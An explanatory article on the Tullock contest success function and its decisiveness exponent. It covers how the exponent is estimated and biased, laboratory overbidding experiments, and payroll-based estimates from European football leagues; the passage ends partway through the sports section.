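# How far spending decides contests: empirical estimates from sports, elections, litigation, war and R&amp;D

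## What the decisiveness exponent measures

In economics, a contest is any situation in which rivals spend resources to raise their chance of winning a prize, and the losers do not get their spending back. Football clubs pay wages to win titles, candidates buy advertising to win seats, litigants hire lawyers, states raise armies, and firms race for patents. In *Contest functions*, a survey of the standard models, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013) treat all of these as applications of one theory. The theory assumes that a rival who spends more wins more often, and the decisiveness exponent measures how much more often.

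The exponent, r, comes from a formula that the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980 to describe rent-seeking, in which people spend money to win a political favour. Other economists have since applied the formula to battles and research races, and have renamed the exponent. Hirshleifer called it the "mass effect parameter" in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989) and the "decisiveness parameter" in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (2000). Fan, Kuang and Lu call it "discriminatory power" in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (2026).

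### The Tullock formula

A contest success function is a formula that turns each rival's input into a probability of winning. For two rivals who put in x1 and x2, Tullock's version is

p1 = x1^r / (x1^r + x2^r)

where p1 is the first rival's chance. The second rival's chance, p2, has the same denominator with x2^r on top. Divide one by the other and the denominators cancel:

p1 / p2 = (x1 / x2)^r

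The left side is the odds of winning, so a rival with an 80% chance has odds of 4 to 1. The odds equal the ratio of the inputs raised to the power r. At r = 1, a side with twice the money has odds of 2 to 1, and each further doubling of its advantage doubles the odds again. Each doubling multiplies the odds by eight at r = 3, but by only 1.41 at r = 0.5.

| r | 10% more than the rival | Twice as much | Ten times as much |
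|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 59% | 76% |
| 1 | 52% | 67% | 91% |
| 2 | 55% | 80% | 99% |
| 3 | 57% | 89% | 99.9% |

A small spending advantage has little effect on the odds anywhere in this range. Even at r = 3, spending 10% more than an opponent raises the chance of winning only from 50% to 57%. The exponent matters most when one side spends considerably more than the other. A side with a tenth of its opponent's money wins about one contest in four at r = 0.5, but only about one in a thousand at r = 3.

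The same relation can be used in reverse to estimate r from win rates. If sides with double the money win 60% of the time, their odds are 1.5 to 1, and r is log(1.5) / log(2), or about 0.58.

With n rivals, each one's chance is its own input raised to r, divided by the sum of everybody's:

p_i = x_i^r / (x_1^r + x_2^r + ... + x_n^r)

Suppose one firm spends 2 and two others spend 1 each. The big spender wins 41% of the time at r = 0.5, 50% at r = 1 and 80% at r = 3. The odds between any two rivals do not depend on what a third spends. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, used this property, called independence from irrelevant alternatives, as the key axiom in deriving the family of formulas that includes Tullock's. The property can fail in elections, where a third candidate may take votes mostly from one of the other two.

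The table's top row shows one limit, r = 0. Any positive number raised to the power 0 is 1, so each of n rivals has a 1/n chance of winning regardless of spending, and the contest is a pure lottery. As r grows without bound, the contest approaches the opposite limit, where the highest spender always wins, even if ahead by only a cent. Economists call this an all-pay auction, because everyone pays their bid but only the top bidder collects. Hirshleifer points out that Lanchester's 1916 equations for combat also sit at this limit, since the larger force (adjusted for fighting quality) wins with certainty.

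Between the limits, r also shows how much luck matters. Suppose each rival's performance is its input multiplied by a random factor, and the better performance wins. Jia and colleagues describe a proof that this set-up yields Tullock's formula if and only if the random factor follows an inverse exponential distribution, whose spread narrows as r rises. The spread varies widely over the range of r in the table. At r = 3, a lucky draw (the 90th percentile) is about 2.8 times an unlucky one (the 10th). At r = 1 it is 22 times as large, and at r = 0.5 it is nearly 480 times as large. With luck that variable, having twice a rival's input is only a modest advantage.

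One more term makes the formula usable on real cases. A home team, an incumbent or a defending army may be the favourite even when both sides put in the same amount. The usual fix is to multiply the odds by a constant:

p1 / p2 = λ (x1 / x2)^r

The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* interpret λ as a measure of relative fighting skill or some other advantage; it equals the odds of winning when efforts are equal. If a home side would win 60% of evenly funded games, λ = 1.5. With twice the visitors' budget and r = 0.5, that side wins 68% of the time. Ignoring home advantage and attributing the full 68% to money would give an exponent of almost 1.1, more than double the true value.

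Theorists care whether r is above or below 1 because below 1 each extra dollar buys less additional chance of winning than the one before, while above 1 the returns rise at first, so a small effort can buy less chance per dollar than a larger one. How much sensible rivals spend also depends on r. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and De Vries, 1994) shows that two equal rivals each spend r/4 of the prize's value as long as r is no more than 2. Above 2, spending that much would cost each rival more than an even chance at the prize is worth.

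### Ratio or difference

Tullock's formula depends on nothing but the ratio of the inputs, which is why economists call it the ratio form. Hirshleifer's 1989 paper set a rival beside it, the difference form, in which only the absolute gap counts:

p1 = 1 / (1 + exp(k (x2 − x1)))

In the difference form, k plays the role that r plays in the ratio form. If one side has 40 units of force and the other has 20, the larger side wins 69% of the time with k = 0.04, one of the values Hirshleifer plots. The ratio form with r = 1 gives nearly the same figure, 67%. If both forces are ten times larger, at 400 and 200, the ratio form still gives 67%, but the difference form gives 99.97% because the gap has grown from 20 units to 200. If both original forces instead grow by 100 units, to 140 and 120, the difference form stays at 69% and the ratio form drops to 54%. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007) state in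 *Economics of Conflict* that, in general, multiplying both forces by the same number leaves the ratio form's probabilities unchanged, and adding the same amount to both leaves the difference form's probabilities unchanged.

Hirshleifer objected that in the ratio form, a side that puts in nothing loses for certain, however little its opponent commits. Peace is therefore impossible in the model, because if both sides disarmed, either could take the whole prize with a single bullet. In the difference form, an unarmed side facing 100 units keeps a 12% chance of winning (or a 12% share of the prize) at k = 0.02, and about 2% at k = 0.04. He also objected that the ratio form puts the steepest gain in the wrong place. He read military experience as showing that extra force helps most at parity, when a force goes from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger. The difference form is steepest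 at parity, while the ratio form is steepest earlier, at about 79 units when r = 3 and the enemy has 100.

He still expected the ratio form to suit fights under near-ideal conditions, with an open battlefield and full information, and the difference form to suit fights with refuges, poor information and tired victors. Which form fits actual battles better is an empirical question. The complaint about zero input matters little in practice for contests where every side spends a substantial sum.

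The ratio form is more practical for comparing fields because its exponent, r, has no units. It is the same whether spending is measured in dollars, euros or thousands of dollars. The difference form's parameter, k, has units such as "per dollar" or "per soldier", so a k from lawsuits can't be compared with a k from tank battles. Inflation can also distort comparisons within one field. If every campaign budget in a country doubled in nominal terms and nothing else changed, every gap would double too, and the difference form with a fixed k would imply that the richer candidate had become a stronger favourite.

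The line between the ratio and difference forms is not sharp. Jia and colleagues note that replacing spending with its logarithm in the difference form gives the ratio form. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages (2016), in *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions*, construct difference-form functions that can keep the same odds when all inputs grow in proportion. *New contest success functions* (2014) contains a family of formulas that lie between the two forms.

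### Money or strength

So far "input" has been vague, which can mislead. A sports club's money pays for players, coaches and scouts, who together produce a team of some strength, and that team plays the match. Jia and colleagues make the same point about armies, where labour and arms produce military capacity, and military capacity is the input to the battle. There are therefore two steps between the budget and the result, and each has its own exponent.

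Suppose strength grows as spending to the power e, and the odds of winning equal the strength ratio to the power s. Then

p1 / p2 = (strength1 / strength2)^s = (spending1 / spending2)^(e × s)

and therefore r = e × s when the input is money. Call r in this case the spending exponent and s the strength exponent.

Say a club spends twice as much as its opponent. Good players are scarce and the rich club mostly bids up their price, so e is only 0.25, and double the budget makes the team 19% stronger. On the pitch strength counts for a lot: s = 2. The odds are 1.19 squared, or 1.41 to 1, and the rich club wins 59% of its matches. Its spending exponent is 0.5, although the strength exponent is four times that. If money turned into strength one for one, the same sport with the same s would give the club an 80% chance. (The numbers are invented, but the gap between the two exponents is an ordinary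 consequence of diminishing returns.)

An exponent measured on strength can therefore be much larger than the exponent on money in the same contest, and a reader who confuses the two will badly misjudge what a budget can do. Where a technology has large economies of scale, however, e exceeds 1 and money decides more than the strength exponent would suggest.

Strength also has no natural unit. If every value of a strength measure is squared, e doubles and s halves, so their product stays the same. A strength exponent is therefore meaningful only for a stated measure, such as runs scored or an index of combat power. The Bradley–Terry model of 1952, a statistical model for comparing competitors in pairs, avoids this problem by definition. *How often does the best team win?* (Lopez, Matthews and Baumer, 2017) gives the model's probability that team i beats team j as π_i / (π_i + π_j), where the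 π's are strengths inferred from the results themselves. This is Tullock's formula with an exponent of 1, but that exponent is uninformative because the model has already scaled strength to fit the results. The spending exponent does not depend on a choice of scale, but naive estimates of it are biased because rivals choose their budgets partly according to their prospects.

### One game or a whole series

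The exponent also depends on what counts as one contest. Let r be 0.5 for a single game, so that the side with twice the money wins 58.6% of the time. Now have the two sides play a best-of-seven series, with each game independent of the others. The richer side wins the series if it takes four games before losing four, and its chance of doing that is

p^4 (1 + 4q + 10q² + 20q³)

where p is its chance in one game and q = 1 − p. The four terms cover a series that ends after four, five, six or seven games. With p = 0.586 the result is 68.2%. Those are odds of 2.15 to 1 from a 2:1 spending advantage, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.10. Nothing about money or players has changed.

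| Format | Chance that the 2:1 spender wins | Effective exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | 58.6% | 0.50 |
| Best of three | 62.7% | 0.75 |
| Best of five | 65.8% | 0.94 |
| Best of seven | 68.2% | 1.10 |
| Majority of 101 games | about 96% | about 4.5 |

When rivals are nearly level, the effective exponent of a series grows roughly with the square root of the number of games. Fan and colleagues describe the limiting case when they explain why some models with many simultaneous battles have no stable solution. By the law of large numbers, a side with any fixed edge in each battle becomes nearly certain to win a majority as the number of battles grows. A series is not quite a Tullock contest, because its effective exponent changes with the spending gap. In the best-of-seven example, the exponent is 1.09 for rivals who are almost level and 1.18 for a tenfold gap. A single exponent therefore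 summarizes a series well over moderate gaps and slightly less well over extreme ones.

The arithmetic above assumes independent games, but the games in a series often depend on each other. Parshakov (2026), in *What a Shorter Contest Really Costs*, measured this dependence in professional Counter-Strike, a team shooting game in which the winners of a round earn money for better weapons in the next. Across 72,576 maps (a map is one match-length contest), the correlation between rounds in the first half was about 0.074, which makes the fifteen rounds of a half equivalent to 7.35 independent ones. In general, N trials with correlation ρ are equivalent to N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ] independent trials. With Parshakov's ρ, seven games would be equivalent to just under five, and the 68% in the table would fall to about 66%. If ρ stayed at that level, no number of rounds could be equivalent to more than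 about 13.5 independent ones, so the favoured side's chance of winning would level off below certainty. Parshakov is explicit that his statistic, which captures how well a format separates the stronger team from the weaker, is not Tullock's r. The correction for dependence still applies, so the table's figures are upper bounds whenever success in one game helps a side to win the next.

In American professional leagues, the length of the season can offset differences in how random single games are. According to *Randomness in Competitions* (2012), the weaker team wins about 44% of baseball games and 37% of American football games. But a baseball season has 162 games and the football season at the time had 16, so the strongest team's chance of finishing with the best record is almost the same, 31% in baseball and 30% in football.

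A sport can produce many upsets because strength counts for little in it or because the teams are nearly equal, so those upset rates are not exponents. Lopez and colleagues, using a decade of betting odds, found that baseball and ice hockey games are closer to coin flips than basketball and American football games, and they attribute this to a narrower spread of team strengths and a smaller home advantage. Two clubs with identical budgets, and no other advantage on either side, each win half the time whatever r is, so r can be estimated only from contests between unequal spenders.

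## How the exponent is estimated, and what biases it

Economists estimate the exponent r by regressing results on spending, by converting an estimate of how spending affects the winning margin, or by working backwards from how much rivals chose to spend. The regressions need contests between unequal spenders, but working backwards doesn't, because it ignores who won and assumes that the rivals spent sensibly.

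### Regressing results on spending

Taking logarithms turns the Tullock formula, with its standing advantage λ, into a straight line:

log(p1 / p2) = log λ + r log(x1 / x2)

The left side is the log-odds of winning, or logit. The slope of the line is r, and the intercept is the log of the standing advantage. Logistic regression, the standard tool for yes-or-no outcomes, estimates both from data on who won each contest and what each side spent.

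Two groups of games show how this separates the effect of spending from home advantage. Suppose home sides win 51.5% of games (log-odds of 0.06) when they have half the visitors' budget and 68% (log-odds of 0.75) when they have twice the visitors' budget. From the first group to the second, the log spending ratio rises by 1.39 (from −0.69 to +0.69) and the log-odds rise by 0.69, so the exponent r is 0.69/1.39, or 0.5. Equal budgets fall halfway between the two groups, where the log-odds are about 0.41, so the home-advantage factor λ is e^0.41, or about 1.5.

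The analyst has to choose side 1 by a rule that doesn't depend on the result, such as always picking the home team, the plaintiff or the attacker. If side 1 is always the winner, the outcome never varies and the exponent can't be estimated. Where the sides have no natural order, the analyst can assign them at random and set λ to 1.

With more than two rivals, the same model has one term per rival and relies on independence from irrelevant alternatives. Jia and colleagues describe a test of that property, in which the analyst estimates the model with every possible winner included, then again with some left out. If the coefficients differ by more than chance allows, the property fails and Tullock's formula is the wrong description of that contest. They report that the property fails in many real contests.

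Draws need a small change. In one version of the model that Jia and colleagues describe, side 1's chance of an outright win is

p1 = x1^r / (x1^r + c x2^r), with c greater than 1

and side 2's chance has the same form, which leaves some probability over for a draw. The log-odds of winning against not winning are then r log(x1/x2) − log c. An analyst who counts a draw as a failure to win therefore still gets r as the slope, and only the intercept moves. Two equal sides draw (c − 1)/(c + 1) of the time, so a sport in which a quarter of even matches are drawn has a c of about 1.67.

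Estimates of r are more precise when rivals' spending differs more. For fairly even contests, the standard error of r is roughly 2 / (d√N), where N is the number of contests and d is the standard deviation of the log spending ratio. If d is 0.5, meaning one side typically spends about 65% more than the other, 400 contests give a standard error of 0.2 and 1,600 give 0.1. If rivals' budgets typically differ by only 10%, 1,600 contests give a standard error of 0.5, which is too large to reliably distinguish r = 0, where spending has no effect, from r = 1.

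### Converting a winning margin

Many studies report how spending changes a margin, such as points or vote share, and never estimate the chance of winning. Their results can still yield an exponent. Suppose

margin = a + b log(x1 / x2) + luck

where luck follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Side 1 wins when the margin is positive, so its chance of winning is

p1 = Φ((a + b log(x1 / x2)) / s)

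where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Statisticians call this the probit model. To turn b and s into r, compare how steeply each formula rises at parity, where p1 is one half. The normal curve has a height of 0.399 at its centre, so in the probit model p1 rises by 0.399 b/s per unit of log spending ratio. In Tullock's formula p1 rises by r × p1 × (1 − p1), which is r/4 at parity. Setting the two slopes equal gives

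r = 4 × 0.399 × b/s ≈ 1.6 b/s

If each unit of log spending ratio is worth 4 points and luck has a standard deviation of 12 points, r is 0.53. The probit model and Tullock's formula then both give a side with double the budget a 59% chance of winning. At ten times the budget, the probit model gives 78% and Tullock's formula 77%, so when r is small the conversion stays accurate even for very unequal budgets. It is less accurate when r is large and the budget gap is wide, because the normal distribution makes extreme upsets less likely than Tullock's formula does.

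The factor of 1.6 assumes that luck is normally distributed, whereas Tullock's formula corresponds to inverse exponential luck. On a log scale, the gap between two rivals' luck is then logistic, a bell shape with slightly fatter tails than the normal. A logistic margin with standard deviation s gives r = 1.81 b/s exactly. The choice between these distributions therefore changes r by about 13%, which is small compared with the errors that come from the spending data.

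The choice of s matters more. Suppose pure luck has a standard deviation of 12 points, and unmeasured differences in strength, unrelated to spending, add another 9. The combined standard deviation is 15, and r falls from 0.53 to 0.43. The lower value is right for forecasting the winner from the two budgets alone, and the higher one for estimating what extra money would do for a side of known strength. An outcome regression that leaves out strength gives an exponent close to 0.43.

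Victory margins carry more information than win-loss results, so a regression on margins needs about a third fewer contests to reach the same precision. However, the margin must be what decides the contest. A party's national vote lead is a poor basis for estimating the exponent if districts determine who governs.

### Working backwards from spending choices

A rival who spends x on a prize worth V expects to gain pV − x. Under Tullock's formula, one more dollar raises p by r p(1 − p)/x. A rival who is maximising expected profit keeps spending until the last dollar buys exactly a dollar's worth of chance:

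V × r p(1 − p) / x = 1, so x = r V p(1 − p)

Two equal rivals each win with probability p = 1/2 and each spend x = rV/4, so r = 4x/V. If the two sides in a lawsuit each spend $150,000 over a $1 million claim, r is 0.6.

The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. If one side is an 80% favourite because of its evidence, the same $150,000 a side implies an r of 0.94. If losing would also invite copycat claims, raising the stake for both sides to $2 million, the original 0.6 falls to 0.3. Any error in V causes an error in r, and outsiders seldom know what a verdict, a seat or a patent is worth to the people fighting over it. The method also assumes that rivals don't mind risk, aren't short of cash, and choose their budgets at the same time.

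This method also cannot produce an estimate above 2 if rivals behave as the theory predicts, however decisive the contest is. Above r = 2, where rV/4 no longer applies, Baye and colleagues show that rivals randomise how much they spend and together spend nearly the whole prize on average. For an $8 prize and bids in ten-cent steps, they calculate that two rivals at r = 3 should spend about $3.90 each, or between 97.5% and 100% of the prize in total. The total would be almost the same at r = 30.

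### Laboratory tests of the spending method

In a laboratory contest the experimenter sets r, so researchers can check whether they can infer it from spending. Participants get some money, choose how much to bid for a prize, and lose their bids whether or not they win. Tullock's formula sets each participant's chance of winning. Millner and Pratt (1989), in *An experimental investigation of efficient rent-seeking*, ran experiments because they thought observing real contests could not settle how much of a prize's value rivals use up in competing for it. Their participants competed in pairs for $8, with r set to 1 in some sessions and 3 in others.

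Chowdhury, Mukherjee and Turocy (2020) ran a larger experiment, reported in *That's the ticket*, with 192 participants, half at the University of East Anglia and half at Purdue University. Groups of four played 30 rounds for a prize of 160 pence, with r = 1. Theory predicts that each player will bid 30 pence. Half the groups read instructions that gave the chance of winning as a formula. The other groups had identical incentives but bought numbered raffle tickets and saw the number of the winning ticket.

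| Contest | True r | Predicted spending | Actual spending | r implied by actual spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, $8 prize (Millner and Pratt) | 1 | $2.00 | $2.24 | 1.12 |
| Two players, $8 prize (Millner and Pratt) | 3 | $3.90 | $3.34 | 1.67 |
| Four players, formula instructions (Chowdhury and colleagues) | 1 | 30p | 51.7p | 1.72 |
| Four players, raffle (Chowdhury and colleagues) | 1 | 30p | 40.7p | 1.36 |

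The method did reasonably well with two players and r = 1, where the estimate was 12% too high, but it failed elsewhere. An analyst with only the spending figures would conclude that the four-player contest with formula instructions (1.72) was slightly more decisive than the two-player contest at r = 3 (1.67), although its true exponent was a third as large. Presenting the four-player contest as a raffle, in both the instructions and the display of each round's result, lowered the implied r from 1.72 to 1.36. In both four-player versions, the group's average bids added up to more than the prize, which no equilibrium allows. Experience helped somewhat, as bids fell over the session from first-round averages of 71 pence under the formula instructions and 57 pence in the raffle.

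These results are typical. Chowdhury and colleagues list the overbidding rates from 37 earlier papers, where the rate is the average bid minus the predicted bid, as a fraction of the predicted bid. The rates range from −0.34 to 2.56, and half of the treatments have a rate of 0.53 or more. Because implied r is proportional to spending, a rate of 0.53 makes the estimate 53% too high, and a rate of 2.56 gives an estimate of 3.56 when the true exponent is 1.

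No single correction works for every estimate, because overbidding depends on the setting. *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024) revisits pooled data from 30 Tullock experiments, in which overbidding rises with the number of contestants, and first rises and then falls as players' budgets grow. In one experiment that Chowdhury and colleagues list, the overbidding rate was 0.30 with two players, 0.59 with four and 2.30 with nine. Overbidding may therefore be less of a problem in lawsuits between two parties than in research races with many entrants, though companies may not overspend to the same degree as students playing for a few pounds.

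Spending is more reliable for comparing exponents than for estimating them. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, reports that most predictions about how spending changes with the set-up hold in the laboratory, even though people spend more than predicted. In the Millner and Pratt data, spending rose when r went from 1 to 3. If litigants in one kind of case spend a much larger share of the stakes than litigants in another, and the cases are otherwise alike, the first kind probably has the higher exponent, though neither exponent would be well measured.

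Hsu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Testing for Monotone Equilibrium Strategies in Games of Incomplete Information*, provide a statistical test of whether rivals in the field play as the theory requires. It applies to a class of games that includes Tullock contests. Each player privately knows how much the prize is worth to them, and in equilibrium, players who value it more should spend more. The analyst can't observe these values, but can calculate the value that would make each player's observed spending optimal, then check that this value rises with spending.

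For most contests of interest here, this check cannot reject equilibrium play. Hsu and colleagues use a Tullock contest with r fixed at 1, in which each extra dollar adds less to the chance of winning than the last. When the cost of effort is proportional to effort, as it is with money, or rises faster, a bigger bid is always consistent with a bigger private value. The laboratory players who bid 51.7 pence for a 160-pence prize would look like people who valued it at about 276 pence. The test can reject equilibrium play only when each extra unit of effort costs a contestant less than the last. Hsu and colleagues applied it to procurement auctions for asphalt paving. They found no violation in a market without known collusion, but did find evidence of violations where collusion had been detected.

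Spending data alone can't distinguish between overspending, a prize bigger than the analyst thinks, and a more decisive contest. Estimating the exponent r from spending choices requires an independent measure of the prize, and even then the laboratory evidence suggests that errors of 50% or more would be common.

### What biases a regression

Regressions on results or margins assume that the standing advantage λ is unrelated to the spending ratio after controlling for whatever the analyst can measure, but they don't assume that anybody spends optimally. If log λ tends to rise by δ for each unit of log spending ratio, the regression gives approximately r + δ instead of r. Economists call such spending endogenous because it depends on the same things that determine the result. Most of the serious problems concern the sign and size of δ.

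**Spending that responds to danger** makes δ negative. Incumbent politicians, for instance, raise more money when they face a strong challenger. Suppose r is truly 0.5. In safe seats, incumbents have a standing advantage of 4 to 1 and spend the same as their challengers, so they win 80% of the time. In dangerous seats, they have no standing advantage and spend twice as much as their challengers, so they win 59% of the time. A regression on these seats would give an exponent of −1.5, which wrongly implies that spending more reduces the chance of winning.

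**Hidden strength** biases the estimate upward when it attracts money. A football club with a good academy and a large fan base earns more and pays higher wages, but it would win more games even without the higher wages. If sides that spend twice as much also tend to have a hidden advantage of 2 to 1, then δ is 1, and a true exponent of 0.5 is estimated as 1.5. Donors who back likely winners, and law firms that put their best people on strong cases, cause the same bias.

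**Selection of who fights** usually biases r towards zero. Parties to a lawsuit tend to settle when both can see who would win, and a weak army tends to avoid battle, so the contests in a data set are often those that looked close beforehand. Suppose only even contests happen. A plaintiff who is outspent two to one then goes to trial only with evidence strong enough to make up the difference, and wins half the time. The win rate is also 50% at every other spending ratio, so the regression gives r = 0 even if spending has a large effect. Spending may also deter opponents from fighting, and those victories never enter the data.

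Dropping contests from the sample because the result was predictable biases the estimated slope, whereas dropping them because the budgets were lopsided only makes the estimate less precise.

**Poorly measured spending** also shrinks the estimate. If the recorded log ratio is the true one plus random error, the regression gives roughly

r × S² / (S² + E²)

where S is the standard deviation of the true log ratio and E that of the error. An error half as large as the real variation costs 20% of r, and an error of equal size costs half. Jia and colleagues regard this as a general problem in estimating contest models, since effort is almost never observable and researchers have to use stand-ins. Researchers on war have used troop numbers and even casualties, neither of which includes morale, intelligence or logistics. Errors that aren't random can do something different. If both sides under-report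 by the same proportion, the ratio is unaffected. If the richer side hides more of its spending, recorded gaps are narrower than the real ones and r comes out too high.

**Feedback during the contest**, where earlier results change current effort, is the last problem Jia and colleagues stress. They illustrate it with Jia's study of professional basketball. A team that is far ahead after three quarters often rests its best players, and a team that has already secured its place in the standings, or has no hope of reaching the playoffs, may stop trying. Jia therefore excluded every game in which one team led by 20 points or more at the end of the third quarter, and every regular-season game after March 31, when each team has about ten games left.

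Deleting the late-season games looks sensible, but deleting the blowouts biases the exponent downward. A 20-point lead is partly a result of being the stronger team, so the remaining games, which were still fairly close with a quarter to play, are ones in which strength has had less chance to show. Selecting close lawsuits lowers the exponent for the same reason.

These biases can cancel, so a plausible estimate is weak evidence. A raw regression estimate of 0.5 could come from a true exponent of 0.5 and clean data, from a true exponent of 1 where sides spend more when they are in danger of losing, or from a contest where spending has no effect and richer sides are stronger for other reasons. Collecting more contests of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but no less biased.

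### Instruments and random assignment

The usual remedy is an instrument, a variable that shifts spending but has no other connection to the result. Jia and colleagues state that it must be correlated with spending after allowing for the other variables in the regression, and uncorrelated with the unexplained part of the result. Researchers can confirm the first requirement with data but have to defend the second mostly by argument.

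An instrument supplies a change in spending whose cause the analyst knows. For example, a change in tax law might happen to raise one side's budget by 20% relative to its opponent's in half of all contests and leave the rest unchanged. If r is 0.5, the favoured side's chance of winning rises from 50% to 52.3%. The log-odds rise by 0.091 and the log spending ratio by 0.182, and dividing the first by the second gives 0.5. Hidden strength does not bias this estimate, because the tax law changed without regard to it. Random errors in the spending records do not bias it either, provided they are unrelated to the law.

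Estimates that use an instrument are imprecise. With 1,000 contests in each half, the standard error on that estimate of r is about 0.5, as large as the exponent. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 48,000 contests. Most fields don't have that many, so a study with a believable instrument often can't rule out either a lottery or a fairly decisive contest. If the instrument hardly changes spending, calculating r means dividing by a number close to zero, and small flaws in the second requirement cause large errors in r.

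Jia and colleagues cite the example of rainfall from research on conflict. Poor rain damages harvests and incomes, which changes the resources people put into fighting. The argument fails if rain affects the outcome in another way, such as by making roads impassable to one side's trucks.

Random assignment meets the second requirement by design. If a lottery decides which candidates receive extra money, or which defendants get a better-funded lawyer, the winners are no stronger on average than the losers. Opponents can still respond by raising their own budgets, and the analyst should then use the lottery as an instrument for the spending ratio that actually resulted. The resulting estimate applies to the kind of money the lottery handed out. A late windfall of 5%, for example, may do less than a 5% increase planned from the start.

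Without a lottery or an instrument, researchers sometimes compare the same two rivals on two occasions. Any fixed advantage cancels out, so the change in log-odds equals r times the change in the log spending ratio. This removes bias from a large fan base or a popular surname, but not from a change in a rival's strength that also changed spending.

### Suitable data and the choice of formula

Good estimates depend on suitable contests. Jia and colleagues adopt five standards from Sunde's 2003 study of professional tennis, and add that many data sets in this field do not meet these standards.

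A standard requirement for estimating contestants' strength is that no group may be unbeaten by the rest. If one group won every match against the others, the best-fitting estimate of the gap in strength between them is infinite. The estimate of r is also infinite when the bigger spender wins every contest in a sample. A small data set with no upsets can show that r is large, but not how large.

Sunde also prefers individuals to teams. A team's result depends on how well its members work together, and members may leave the effort to others. Jia and colleagues cite a 2011 laboratory experiment in which people put in less when competing in a group than when competing alone. The remaining standards are that each contest has exactly two sides, which rules out coalitions; that everyone knows the prize and the other side's characteristics in advance; and that long-term benefits are filtered out.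 A club that signs a teenager is partly buying wins in future seasons, so this year's results will understate what the money does.

Tennis meets most of these conditions and war meets few. The contests with the best data are not necessarily those where people most want to know r, so researchers often have to use data that violate a condition and judge whether this biases the estimate up or down.

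Researchers must also choose which formula to fit. Jia and colleagues compare Tullock's ratio form, the logit (the difference form from Hirshleifer's work) and the probit, and conclude that the three are "practically indistinguishable with data". Their review of earlier attempts supports this. Burke and Zinnes found in 1965 that a probit model predicted three data sets considerably better than a logit. A year later, Hohle found that the logit did better on all six of his data sets. Batchelder concluded in 1983 that a reliable test would need an unrealistic amount of data, and Stern, using the 1986 National League baseball season, found very little difference.

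Logit and probit are hard to tell apart because, with their scales matched, their predicted chances of winning never differ by more than about one percentage point. Measuring a 70% win rate to within one point takes more than 8,000 contests, all at the same spending ratio.

The ratio and difference forms are also hard to tell apart because they give almost the same probabilities when contests are fairly even and all about the same size. When one side spends 115 and the other 85, for example, the log of the ratio is 0.302 and the gap divided by the average is 0.300, so a ratio form with exponent r nearly matches a difference form with k equal to r divided by average spending. Distinguishing them requires contests of very different sizes, such as village and national elections, and those differ in many ways besides money.

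Jia and colleagues suggest comparing formulas with the Bayes factor. The analyst calculates how probable the observed results are under each formula, averaging over the plausible values of its parameters, and divides the first probability by the second. On the scale they quote, from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, a factor below 1/100 is decisive evidence against the first formula, and a factor between about 1/3 and 1 is very slight evidence against it. This gives a fair comparison between formulas with different structures, but the factor will still be near 1 when two formulas make nearly identical predictions, because the contests don't contain enough information to distinguish them.

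The choice of formula hardly matters for predictions inside the range of the data. It matters when someone estimates the exponent r from rivals whose budgets differ by 30% and applies it to rivals whose budgets differ tenfold, because formulas that agree closely in the first range can diverge in the second.

In 2013, Jia and colleagues found little empirical work on contest functions, although they called the theoretical literature mature. Many studies cover tournaments, including golf, motor racing, poultry farming and the pay of chief executives, but most of them test whether bigger prizes draw out more effort. Very few examine how effort affects the chance of winning, which is the relationship that r describes.

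## Sports: wage bills, points scored and winning

Team sport suits the Tullock formula better than most fields do. Two sides meet under fixed rules, a league plays hundreds of matches a season, and many clubs publish accounts that show what they pay their players. Wage bills also vary widely, from €7.6 million to €371.7 million a year across the top divisions of England, Spain, Italy and France between 2009/10 and 2015/16 (Garcia-del-Barrio and Agnese, 2021, *Does Compliance with Financial Fair Play Rules Improve the Football Clubs’ Sport Performance*). This variation makes it possible to estimate the spending exponent with some precision.

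### Payroll in four European leagues

The most useful estimates come from *Financial fair play in European football* (Peeters and Szymanski, 2014). In 2010 UEFA, the governing body of European football, announced that clubs in its competitions would have to cover their football spending with football income. To predict the effect on wages and results, Peeters and Szymanski estimated how many points a club loses when it cuts its payroll. They used 23,592 matches played between 1998 and 2011 in the top two divisions of England, Italy and France and the top division of Spain.

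Their model gives each match a hidden score:

y = (x_i p_i^β) / (x_j p_j^β) × exp(ε)

Here i is the home side and j the visitor. Each side's season payroll is p, and x is its productivity, meaning whatever lets one club get more from the same wage bill than another, such as scouting, training facilities or team spirit. The return parameter β measures how strongly payroll affects results and has a separate value for each division. The last term, ε, is luck, which is normally distributed. The home side wins if y is above an upper threshold, the visitors win if y is below a lower threshold, and the match is a draw if y falls in between.

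This is close to Tullock's formula with a standing advantage. The ratio x_i/x_j plays the role of λ, and home advantage appears as thresholds that are easier for the home side to clear. Peeters and Szymanski assume that only the ratio of payrolls matters and do not test this against a difference form. Because luck is normally distributed here, β has to be multiplied by 1.6, the conversion for probit models, to give the exponent r in the last column.

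| Division | β, no control for productivity | β, fixed effects | β, productivity proxies | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, first | 0.691 (0.044) | 0.300 (0.111) | 0.591 (0.064) | 0.48 to 1.11 |
| Spain, first | 0.306 (0.023) | 0.246 (0.081) | 0.259 (0.031) | 0.39 to 0.49 |
| Italy, first | 0.383 (0.028) | 0.154 (0.136) | 0.384 (0.031) | 0.25 to 0.61 |
| France, first | 0.414 (0.045) | 0.458 (0.197) | 0.434 (0.052) | 0.66 to 0.73 |
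| England, second | 0.228 (0.032) | 0.069 (0.079) | 0.221 (0.040) | 0.11 to 0.36 |
| Italy, second | 0.302 (0.053) | 0.068 (0.139) | 0.309 (0.058) | 0.11 to 0.49 |
| France, second | 0.207 (0.073) | 0.116 (0.156) | 0.193 (0.078) | 0.19 to 0.33 |

(Standard errors in brackets.)

For England's first division, the estimate with productivity proxies is 0.591, and the thresholds are 0.519 and 1.120, or −0.656 and 0.113 in logs. If two clubs are equally productive and have equal payrolls, the home side wins when luck exceeds 0.113, which happens 45% of the time. If the home side has twice the visitors' payroll, its log score rises by 0.591 × 0.693, or 0.41. It then wins when luck exceeds −0.30, which happens 62% of the time.

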